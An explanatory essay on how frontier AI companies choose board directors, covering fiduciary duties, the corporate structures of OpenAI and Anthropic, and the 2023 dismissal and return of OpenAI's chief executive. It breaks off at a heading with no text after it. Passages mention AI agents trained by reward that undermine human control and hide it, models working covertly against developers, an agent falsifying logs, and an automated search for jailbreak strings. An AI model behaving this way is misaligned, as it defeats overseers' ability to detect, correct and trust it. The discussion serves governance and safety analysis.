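# What makes a frontier AI company's board effective: safety expertise, governance maturity and ties to competitors

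## What the board of a frontier AI company is and what it decides

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and its board of directors is the small group with final legal authority over it. Some people want to fill the board with directors who have safety expertise, meaning they know enough to judge for themselves whether an AI system is dangerous and whether the safeguards work. Others put governance maturity first, meaning experience in running boards, supervising chief executives and handling crises. People also disagree about when competitor ties should keep a candidate off the board. These ties are the jobs, board seats, investments, contracts, family relationships and past roles that link a director to a rival company.

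Frontier AI companies have recently recruited board members from both finance and AI safety research. In July 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, added the chief executives of two banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of Bank of New York Mellon, and made Vince chair of its audit committee, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. Two months later the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's research on alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, chose Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, who does not fit neatly into either group. It cited his record of bringing more than 35 medicines through one of the most heavily regulated industries.

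### Directors and their duties

A board oversees a company but does not run it. The directors choose and supervise the chief executive, who hires the managers who direct everyone else. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), a legal study of AI start-ups, lists the usual work of a start-up's board as hiring and firing senior managers, approving pay, stock options and budgets, and advising on long-term choices such as a sale of the company. Most directors have other jobs. They meet several times a year and work largely from papers that managers write. They act by vote, so a single director cannot order an engineer to shut down a system.

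Directors owe the company two main duties. Under the duty of care, they must inform themselves of the material information reasonably available before they decide, and deliberate with proper attention. Under the duty of loyalty, they must act in good faith for the company, not for their own profit or for another organisation they serve. In Delaware, where Anthropic and most large US companies are incorporated, courts rarely second-guess a decision that disinterested directors made in good faith and on adequate information. Directors may also rely on reports from officers and outside experts. A director who read the papers, questioned the experts and still misjudged a model has very probably met the duty of care. So the law leaves open whether a board needs people who can judge the model themselves. Ties to competitors raise a harder legal problem, since a director who serves two rivals owes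 loyalty to both.

An independent director is not an executive and has no material relationship with the company. The exact test depends on the applicable rule, but the usual tests look mainly at ties to the company itself. A candidate could therefore count as independent while owning shares in the company's closest rival, which is one reason to check competitor ties separately. Exchanges also grant exemptions. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it need not have an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the sister of its chief executive, on the committee.

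A board committee is a smaller group of directors who take charge of one subject, such as the accounts or safety. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board and oversees safety and security across the organisation. In October 2026, Anthropic's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher. Fan and Nguyen want legislators to require AI start-ups' boards to have a safety committee.

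Observer status and recusal let a company use someone whose position makes full participation difficult. A non-voting observer attends board meetings and receives the papers. A director who is recused withdraws from a discussion or vote in which they have a conflicting interest. Christiano's appointment involves both observer status and recusal. He sits on the Foundation's board but is only an observer on the board of the business. He also remains a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates frontier models, where he will recuse himself from everything that concerns OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This recusal protects the government's work and leaves him free to speak at OpenAI, but the government loses his help with evaluating frontier models, which is what he had been doing there.

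The last term is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that US companies file before selling shares to the public, describes a balance among stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal structure protects directors who give up revenue for safety, but it does much less to make reluctant directors do so. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2023, when it explained that the structure gives its directors latitude without making them directly accountable to anyone besides stockholders. In an ordinary corporation, only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors.

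### Three kinds of company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since October 2025 the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business it controls has been a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the shares when the reorganisation closed, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27 per cent, but it alone appoints the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board. OpenAI says this is because separate boards would fragment governance. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reports that watchdog groups object because the same people run both the business and the charity that should hold it to its mission.

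Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake, elect part of the board, at present four of seven directors. NDTV Profit notes in *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive and can only change the directors who can. Anthropic expected the trustees to deal with extreme events, not everyday decisions. When the company listed its shares in November 2026, its seven co-founders kept 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. This makes Anthropic more like founder-controlled technology companies than its trust might suggest, a comparison Lichtenberg (2026) draws in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

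Other frontier laboratories are part of large public companies. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of the votes at Meta with less than 15 per cent of its shares, and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, gave Elon Musk shares with extra votes before its listing in June 2026, as the reporter Cory Weinberg notes. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose shares are widely held but whose two founders have roughly half of the votes. The boards that can dismiss the chief executives of these companies also oversee an advertising or rocket business, and a question about one AI model may never reach them unless managers raise it. No outside body like the Foundation or the trust chooses directors to guard a mission, and a founder with a majority of the votes can replace a director who opposes him.

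### The decisions that can reach the board

The board's strongest power is to appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Directors need little knowledge of AI to use it, but they must know whether the chief executive tells them the truth, who could take over immediately, and how staff and investors would react. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 for a lack of candour, and he returned as chief executive within days.

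To judge whether a model should be released, a director needs to know what it can do in the hands of someone determined to misuse it, which dangers the testers had no time to examine, whether the safeguards hold under attack, and the consequences of a delay. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a person he designates makes the decision (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. In that case the committee's papers all support release, so the power is useful only if some member can find grounds for a halt elsewhere. It is less clear who has the final say on a release at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit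 requirement to defer to the board on such a question.

**Pausing training.** Some of the danger comes before any release. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, argues that companies may soon automate AI research itself, that progress could then accelerate very quickly, and that there is a meaningful risk of irreversibly losing control of AI systems in the very near term. He says his forecast is uncertain and that full automation might take several months or several years. If he is even roughly right, a board that reviews only product launches would consider these risks too late. The board has to know how much research the company's models already do, what access those models have inside the company, what finding would justify a halt, and what would have to change before training resumed.

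Directors also have to know what a pause would do to the business. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's prospectus as a plan that depends on using AI to improve AI, containing a warning that rivals will win if Anthropic fails to do this. He concludes that the company will not slow down on its own. If his interpretation is right, a director who proposes a pause is arguing against the business plan.

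**Changing the safety policy.** A safety policy is the company's written rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it requires at each level of capability. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Before voting on an amendment, a director should know what the current wording forbids, who asked for the change, and whether a model now in training is close to the threshold being changed. An experienced director without technical training can learn all of this by asking. Judging whether the new threshold is sensible takes technical expertise, which the director must either have or get from someone else.

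**Approving large investments and partnerships.** Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand before the share sale. The sale then raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Directors must judge whether revenue can cover such commitments and what each partner gets in return, which is ordinary work for a bank's chief executive. But the contracts also affect safety. If the company must pay for computing power whether or not it releases a model, delaying a release costs it more, which makes it harder for the directors who approved the contract to vote for a pause later.

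### Four conditions for stopping a dangerous decision

Suppose that managers are about to release a model whose safeguards do not work. The board will stop them only if all of the following hold:

1. The directors hear about the problem in time.
2. They understand it.
3. Enough of them are willing to object.
4. The company obeys their order.

Safety expertise is meant to help the board understand problems. A specialist can read a test report and see that the testers asked the wrong question, while a colleague sees only a passing result. Expertise also helps the board find out about problems, since a specialist knows which results to ask for.

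Governance maturity is meant to help a board learn what is happening in the company and get its orders followed. A director who has supervised chief executives knows how to insist on regular reports and notice when an answer avoids the question. The same director should know that, before giving an unwelcome order, the board needs a successor in place, legal advice, and some support among staff and investors. In 2023, OpenAI's board had an undisputed legal right to dismiss Altman, but he was reinstated after nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave.

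Excluding people with ties to competitors is meant to ensure that directors are willing to object for the right reasons. A director with money in a rival may gain when the company delays a product, so colleagues will discount that director's arguments for delay. A director who hopes for a job or a contract elsewhere in the industry may prefer not to object at all. Such ties can also keep information from the board, because managers will hesitate to share secrets with a director who has a board seat or a close friend at a competitor.

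Financial interests, like competitor ties, can threaten directors' willingness to act, and companies often pay directors in their own shares. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both of OpenAI's boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Anthropic addresses this with a trust whose members, according to Anthropic (2026), hold no equity in the company. That removes the trustees' financial motive, but the directors they elect are the ones who vote on releases.

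A board fails if it misses any one of the four conditions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it has an 80 per cent chance of meeting each and that the chances are independent. It would then meet all four about 41 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the chance of hearing about the problem fell to 20 per cent, the total would drop to about 10 per cent. Perfect understanding would raise that only to about 13 per cent, whereas doubling the chance of hearing would double it. In practice the chances are not independent, because managers who doubt that anyone would obey the board have less reason to keep it informed. Still, much of the disagreement over who should sit on these boards reflects different guesses about which condition is weakest.

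## How OpenAI's board was replaced in November 2023

OpenAI replaced most of its board in November 2023, after a five-day fight over its chief executive. This is the most fully documented selection of directors at a frontier AI company, because Elon Musk, a co-founder who now competes with OpenAI through xAI, sued the company and his lawyers obtained many of the participants' private messages and sworn testimony.

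### A board that could not fill its empty seats

OpenAI's tax filing for 2021 listed ten directors, as Loeber notes in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, though two probably held the same seat in turn. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk, left that autumn. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, seems to have taken his place. Three of the remaining nine directors left in 2023, two because of ties to other AI companies, and the board replaced none of them.

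That left six directors. Sam Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three worked elsewhere: Toner; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Appointing a new director required four votes, and no candidate could get them.

The little that is known about the candidates comes mainly from TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a second-hand summary of reporting by Keach Hagey, who wrote a book about Altman. The board was deadlocked for a year over which AI safety expert to appoint. Toner and McCauley felt they lacked the technical depth to judge the risks of OpenAI's GPT models. Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked the safety candidates whom other directors wanted. The digest names only one of these candidates, and the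 garbled name is almost certainly that of Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher at Open Philanthropy.

The digest gives no reason for the objection to Cotra. Altman may have seen her as a vote for the other side as well as a specialist, because she came from the organisation that Karnofsky had run and Toner had worked for. The board was split three against three, so the next director would decide every contested question. That probably made it hard for directors to discuss a candidate's knowledge of AI without also considering how the candidate would vote.

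Altman was partly responsible for the stalemate. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who sides with the directors who dismissed Altman, argues in *OpenAI #12* that Altman had five loyal directors on the earlier nine-member board, not counting Sutskever. Altman could have replaced his departing allies while he still had a majority, but he left their seats empty.

### The dismissal and the reasons for it

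In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that criticised OpenAI. CNBC's *Sam Altman’s back. Here’s who’s on the new OpenAI board* summarises its argument that, by launching ChatGPT, OpenAI had pushed other companies to rush out chatbots and cut short their internal safety reviews. The paper also described Anthropic's approach more favourably. Altman wanted Toner off the board. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should go, but McCauley had not said that.

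Altman has not conceded that he lied. But The Star's *OpenAI's Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023) reports that, while negotiating his return, he offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views when he lobbied for Toner's removal. His opponents are therefore unlikely to have invented the episode. Her removal mattered because, if nobody replaced her, the three executives on the board would outnumber the outside directors three to two.

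Sutskever, however, had already turned against Altman and had gathered about seventy pages of Slack messages as evidence against him and Brockman, according to The New Yorker (discussed in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI #16*). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had brought her own complaints. Toner says two executives told the board that October that they could not trust Altman (Zeff, 2024, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'*). With Sutskever, the outside directors had four of the six votes.

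Four of OpenAI's directors removed Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023. They had told Murati the night before that she would be interim chief executive, and Sutskever told Altman at noon on a video call. Brockman was not on the call. The directors removed him as chairman but wanted him to stay as president. He resigned that evening, writing to staff, "based on today's news, i quit" (Fortune, 2023). The directors' public statement gave one reason for Altman's removal, that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but included no examples.

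The examples came out over the next two and a half years. The best known is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner and McCauley testified that they had no notice of it and learned of it from Twitter, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit. McCauley called this "extremely concerning". Toner was less surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed". Altman described the launch as a research preview of existing technology. He said the board had discussed a chat product for months, but acknowledged that he probably had not emailed the directors about this release.

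Other incidents concerned the safety board that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, its largest investor, to review models before release. TBPN Digest recounts that in the winter of 2022 Altman told directors the safety board had approved three contested enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's formal agreement. Altman and Brockman did not mention the test during a six-hour meeting of OpenAI's board, and one independent director heard about it in a corridor afterwards.

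Directors also discovered that Altman personally owned OpenAI's start-up fund, after one of them overheard a remark at a dinner party. The financial conflict was smaller than it sounds, since Altman took neither fees nor a share of the profits. But he had presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company, and he should have told the other directors about the fund.

Murati and McCauley repeated some of the charges under oath in 2026. Murati said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). In recorded testimony, McCauley grouped the board's concerns into resistance to oversight, lies, and warnings from senior managers (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).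 "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial report that Altman testified he had not tried to deceive the board and felt bad about "misunderstandings". That word might describe the ChatGPT launch, but it fits Murati's testimony less well, because she described a statement about what a lawyer had said, and the Journal reported that the lawyer denied saying it.

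The directors argued that they could not rely on what the chief executive told them, including about safety reviews. Their argument was not that a particular model was about to cause a disaster.

### Staff, Microsoft and the return

The four directors had reason to expect support inside the company, since much of their information came from its executives. But they told very few people what they knew. Mowshowitz interprets the Journal's account to mean that they kept quiet largely to protect Murati as a source, and that they did not explain the dismissal even to her when they asked her to take over. Fortune (2023) reports that by Sunday she was among the managers pressing for Altman's return and the board's resignation. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

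On Monday more than 95 per cent of the staff signed a letter threatening to resign unless Altman and Brockman came back, according to *OpenAI's alignment problem*, a newsletter column written as events unfolded. Murati signed first. Sutskever, who had delivered the dismissal three days earlier, also signed, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a summary of Karen Hao's book on OpenAI by the Chinese magazine 中国企业家杂志. Staff may have been motivated by money as well as loyalty to Altman. Nearly 800 employees stood to profit from a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion, and they would have lost that gain if the company had collapsed.

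Microsoft made the threat to resign much easier to carry out. It had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal only ten to fifteen minutes before Altman did. Within about a day, its lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary to employ him and anyone who followed. Matching the pay and unvested shares of OpenAI's staff would have cost roughly $25 billion, as Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed in his deposition. Nadella said he would have preferred not to hire them all, but the worst outcome would have been for them to join competitors.

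The directors could still refuse. Toner later said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members*). By Sunday the board had agreed in principle to step down but would not do so formally, and its members were vetting possible successors. Altman wanted some of the existing directors gone before he came back, so much of the bargaining was now about who would supervise him.

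### The text thread of 21 November

On the Tuesday, Altman discussed possible directors by text with Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Nadella then added Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, to the conversation. Most of the candidates' names were not public until Nadella testified in May 2026, when GeekWire published them from an unredacted copy of the texts.

| Person | Background | What the texts record | Later on OpenAI's board? |
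|---|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene | Former head of Google Cloud | Nadella objected; Scott wrote "strong, strong no" | No |
| Bing Gordon | Venture capitalist, 14 years on Amazon's board | Scott suggested him; Nadella objected | No |
| Belinda Johnson | Former chief operating officer of Airbnb | Scott called her "great"; Nadella liked the message | No |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Yes, from March 2024 |
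| Ursula Burns | Former head of Xerox | Nadella suggested her | No |
| Anne Sweeney | Former Disney-ABC president, Netflix director | Smith suggested her as "solid, thoughtful, calm" | No |
| Leslie Kilgore | Former marketing chief of Netflix | Smith suggested her; Scott agreed | No |
| Amy Rao, Emilie Choi, Julia Hartz, Ciporra Herman, Maynard Webb, Jeff Weiner | Human Rights Watch, Coinbase, Eventbrite, Facebook finance, LiveOps, LinkedIn | Scott suggested all six | No |
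| Kevin Scott | Microsoft's chief technology officer | Offered himself as a joke; Nadella disliked it | No |
| Larry Summers | Former US Treasury secretary | Altman proposed him; Smith had doubts | Yes, until November 2025 |
| Bret Taylor | Former chair of Twitter's board | Altman proposed him | Yes, as chair |
| Adam D'Angelo | Head of Quora | Altman proposed keeping him | Yes, already a director |

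Nearly everyone on the list had run a large organisation or a major part of one, but nobody was known for work on AI safety. Of the people the Microsoft executives suggested, Scott was closest to the work of building frontier models, and he had suggested himself as a joke.

Nadella testified that he objected to Greene and Gordon because they had ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. Greene had left Google in 2019, and Gordon had already stepped down from Amazon's board, though he kept some connection to the company. OpenAI might well have rejected both for its own reasons, since Google was its main rival and Amazon had announced a large investment in Anthropic two months earlier. But Nadella's stated reason was competition with Microsoft, and links to Microsoft don't seem to have counted against anyone. Weiner had run LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and Scott mentioned Kilgore's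 past seat on LinkedIn's board while agreeing that she was a good choice.

Summers was harder to agree on. Altman had first spoken of a five-member board but later proposed one made up of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director, and Taylor would handle an investigation into the dismissal. Smith warned Altman, "Your future would be decided by Larry", and called Summers smart but "so mercurial" and too risky. Altman wrote, "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether the others could live with the arrangement. Nadella asked for Summers' phone number.

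Smith judged Summers by how he might treat the chief executive. This was a very poor test for a board whose first job was to find out whether the chief executive had misled the previous board. The exchange is also evidence that Microsoft did not simply pick the board, because Smith, its president, advised against Summers, who was appointed anyway.

The old directors also had influence, mostly outside the thread. Shear was talking to them that day, and D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, kept his seat. Taylor and Summers later wrote that the former board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. The documents GeekWire read came from exhibits Musk's lawyers had chosen to support his case, so they probably show more of Altman's side of the bargaining than of the directors'.

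OpenAI announced the settlement that night. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and Altman and Brockman did not regain theirs. Confino (2023), in *Larry Summers, who more and more thinks ‘ChatGPT is coming for the*, described the new board as more favourable to Altman. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

The new board had no AI safety researcher until August 2024, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that she had worried because the replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience". Toner and McCauley were not technical researchers either, but Toner studied AI risk professionally.

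### Nadella's testimony and Musk's reading of the thread

At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested for OpenAI's board had a safety background. Nadella answered that he did not think safety was the problem and that the board needed "the right sort of maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up."

He did not define "maturity", but the rest of his testimony makes his meaning fairly clear. He called the old board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city". The explosion he feared was a company collapsing and its staff scattering among competitors, not an accident with an AI model. To him, a mature board was one that could deal with its chief executive without causing such a collapse. The chapter on governance maturity covers whether such experience should come first when a company picks directors.

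Nadella also said that nobody had given him a specific explanation of the dismissal beyond the public statement. If he did not know what the directors had found, he had little basis for ruling out safety as a reason, and some of their findings concerned safety reviews of models that Microsoft was using. The directors are largely to blame for his lack of information, since they kept their reasons from their largest investor and their staff.

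Nadella was hardly a neutral judge. In testimony that GeekWire reported, he described Microsoft as having taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI", and Musk's lawyer showed him a January 2023 memo that projected a $92 billion return on $13 billion of investment. Microsoft therefore had a strong interest in keeping OpenAI stable. OpenAI's charity did too, because it could not pursue its mission through a company without employees, so Nadella's interest doesn't prove his advice wrong.

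Musk's lawyers cited the thread as evidence of Microsoft's control. They argued that its executives were screening the people who would run the nonprofit, even though Microsoft had no formal role in governing it. Nadella replied that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Legally he was right, because the old directors could have appointed Greene that afternoon. A Microsoft executive testified that the company had "zero voting rights".

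In practice they could not have ignored Microsoft without serious consequences. Microsoft supplied the computing power, had put up most of the money, and had a standing offer to hire the staff, so it did not need to threaten anyone for its objections to carry weight. GeekWire called the result "something closer to a shadow veto", which seems about right in the cases of Greene and Gordon but too strong for the board as a whole.

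### What the trial decided

On 18 May 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. Microsoft, which he had accused of aiding OpenAI's alleged breach of its charitable trust, was also cleared. The judge had told the jury that this would follow if it cleared OpenAI.

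OpenAI won the case on a question of deadlines. The jury did not decide whether Altman had deceived the directors, whether they were right to dismiss him, or whether Microsoft had too much say in choosing their successors. The verdict therefore does not confirm Altman's account of 2023 or refute Musk's reading of the thread.

The testimony is still useful if readers remember which side called each witness. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, said a board cannot accept a chief executive who skips a safety review and falsely says that none was required, even if the model turns out to be safe. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers would prove those facts. When OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that he knew nothing about AI technology, he answered that he did not need to in order to describe a board's responsibilities. He seems right about this, at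 least where a required review never took place.

Kolter, a safety researcher who had by then spent almost two years on the new board, gave the most relevant evidence on the other side. OpenAI's lawyers called him as a witness, and he testified that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety. He joined nine months after the crisis, so his evidence has little bearing on whether the old board had cause to act.

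### Two accounts of what had failed

Toner and McCauley thought the failure was that information did not reach the board. Toner said in 2024 that all four directors had concluded "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). She repeated this explanation in an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, saying that the directors had not received what they needed to make sure the company was doing the right thing, and that they could not do their job without trust in the chief executive.

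Taylor and Summers rejected much of this in The Economist in May 2024, replying to an article there by Toner and McCauley. They relied on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which the new board had commissioned and the two of them had overseen. The firm conducted dozens of interviews, including with Toner and McCauley, and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. It also found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

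The summary also faulted the directors for acting quickly, without warning important stakeholders, without a full inquiry, and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. Mowshowitz thinks they were right to dismiss Altman but agrees that they botched it.

These accounts differ less than the exchange in The Economist suggested. Both describe a breakdown of trust, and both are compatible with the board having had the legal right to act as it did. It remains unclear whether Altman's conduct justified the loss of trust, and the published summary does not address the alleged falsehoods individually. According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley complained that OpenAI had not explained how the review reached its conclusion or shared the report inside or outside the company. OpenAI could have settled much of this by publishing the report.

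The finding about product safety also doesn't rule out a broader concern about safety. A board that dismisses a chief executive may have no objection to any particular product but still worry about safety, if it thinks he gives false answers about which safety reviews have taken place. Murati's sworn testimony, two years after the review, makes that worry look better founded. But Taylor and Summers, who had access to far more of the evidence than outsiders have, decided that Altman should stay.

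The safety specialist whom the old board failed to appoint may not have changed much. A specialist might have asked for the GPT-4 approvals sooner, but could not have reviewed a launch that nobody mentioned to the board. Technical knowledge also would not have helped the directors keep Murati's support. More experienced directors might have told her their reasons and prepared a fuller statement before acting, but they would still have faced employees with a great deal of money at stake and an investor ready to hire those employees.

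In November 2026, Toner told The Verge's podcast Decoder that she would "of course" vote the same way again and that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). Asked whether Altman could be trusted, she said her position was clear, but that the world would be in bad shape if it had to depend on one person being trustworthy. She wanted different structures that would involve more people and points of view in the decisions.

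## Choosing directors for safety expertise

The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman had earlier spent a year deadlocked over which AI safety expert to appoint. The choice would have been hard even for a board whose members got along, because AI safety covers several fields, and an expert in one may know little about the others.

### Five kinds of safety expertise

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, can help a board decide whether to let a model do AI research inside the company with little supervision. Developers train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. Christiano warns that agents trained to maximise reward may learn to undermine human control and hide that they have done so. A director who takes this possibility seriously will not accept good behaviour in tests as proof of safety, because such an agent would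 behave well in tests too. Alignment expertise helps little when the board decides how much to spend on protecting the company's network from thieves.

Specialists in model evaluation measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. One of them, Zico Kolter, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and OpenAI cited his automated methods for testing the robustness of AI models. In 2023 he and three colleagues published a program that searched for strings of text that made chatbots answer requests they normally refuse. Strings that worked on freely available models often worked on commercial ones too. A director with this background can judge whether test results support a release, but has no special authority on how much risk the public should bear. The board also decides that question whenever it approves a threshold in the safety policy.

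Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, brought cybersecurity expertise to OpenAI's board when he joined in June 2024. He had led US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency until earlier that year, according to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*. Someone with that experience can advise on whether a hostile state could steal a model, and therefore whether the company should improve its defences before it trains a more valuable one. But he would have to ask an alignment researcher whether a well-guarded model might be deceiving its operators.

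Biosecurity specialists know how people make dangerous pathogens and at which steps they usually fail. That knowledge helps a board decide whether to release a model that gives good advice on laboratory work, but not whether to halt training because an agent has falsified its logs.

The last kind of expertise comes from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, where managers have spent decades learning how to get bad news reported and who should be able to stop work. A director from one of them could tell the board that the company's safety staff should not report to the managers who are trying to launch the product. The same director would have trouble judging a new threshold for dangerous capabilities, because airlines set their limits partly by studying past crashes and nobody has a comparable record of AI disasters.

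### What a non-expert has to take on trust

The main argument for appointing directors with safety expertise is that they can assess the evidence themselves instead of deferring to management. When a board reviews a release, nearly all the evidence comes from the people who built and tested the model. A director who cannot interpret it must trust a summary, usually from management, whose judgement the board is supposed to be checking. The review then cannot change management's decision, and the board repeats any mistake management has made.

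OpenAI's first safety committee came close to this situation. According to OpenAI, four directors led the committee when the board formed it in May 2024: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Altman. OpenAI technical experts also sat on it, but they worked for the management it was meant to check. None of the four directors was a safety researcher, and the one who knew most about the company's models was Altman, its chief executive. He left the committee that September, and Kolter became its chair.

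Misreading a test result can make a model seem much safer than it is. Suppose managers report that a model refused 98 per cent of requests for help with a weapon. Someone who wants the answer can reword the request and try again. If each attempt has an independent 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is about 87 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A specialist would ask how many times the testers tried, how skilled they were, and whether they used an automated attack like Kolter's.

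The argument for choosing directors with safety expertise is weaker when managers are dishonest. Helen Toner, who was not a technical researcher, caught the discrepancy over GPT-4's safety approvals by asking for the paperwork, which any director can do. Specialists are most valuable when managers honestly believe a model is safe but have overlooked something.

Directors could in principle learn the safety expertise they need. One commenter on an online forum guessed that fifteen hours a week of reading and training small models would give a capable director most of the necessary knowledge within a year. That seems optimistic for alignment, where researchers disagree about basic questions. Few directors have that much time, either. OpenAI's tax filing for 2022 listed several outside directors as working three hours a week.

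### Hired advisers and the lone expert

A board can get expert advice without appointing an expert as a director, and it should do so for detailed work, because no part-time director can match a team that examines a model for months. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, whether testers can provoke such behaviour, whether it has already happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it.

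The terms also show what a hired adviser cannot do. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. These terms are fairly good for a contractor, but Mowshowitz points out that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

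Advisers can do most of a specialist director's work, but they can replace much less of the director's judgement. Even an adviser with unlimited access answers the questions the board asks, and has no vote. Someone on the board has to know which questions to ask and what to do when two advisers disagree.

If a board appoints only one safety specialist, the other directors may defer to that person instead of management, and the specialist can be mistaken, busy or under pressure like anyone else. US securities regulators anticipated a similar problem when they required companies to disclose whether their audit committees include a financial expert. They specified that naming an expert does not reduce the other members' duties. But directors will find it hard to fulfil their duty to think for themselves if they know too little about safety to disagree with the specialist.

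A second specialist helps more than a rule does. When two experts disagree in front of their colleagues, the lay directors at least learn that the matter is unsettled, and they can ask each expert what evidence would change his mind. For two years Kolter was the only AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, and he also chaired the committee that most needed one. (His business interests matter to this too, and come up with the screening of competitor ties.)

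### The appointment of Paul Christiano

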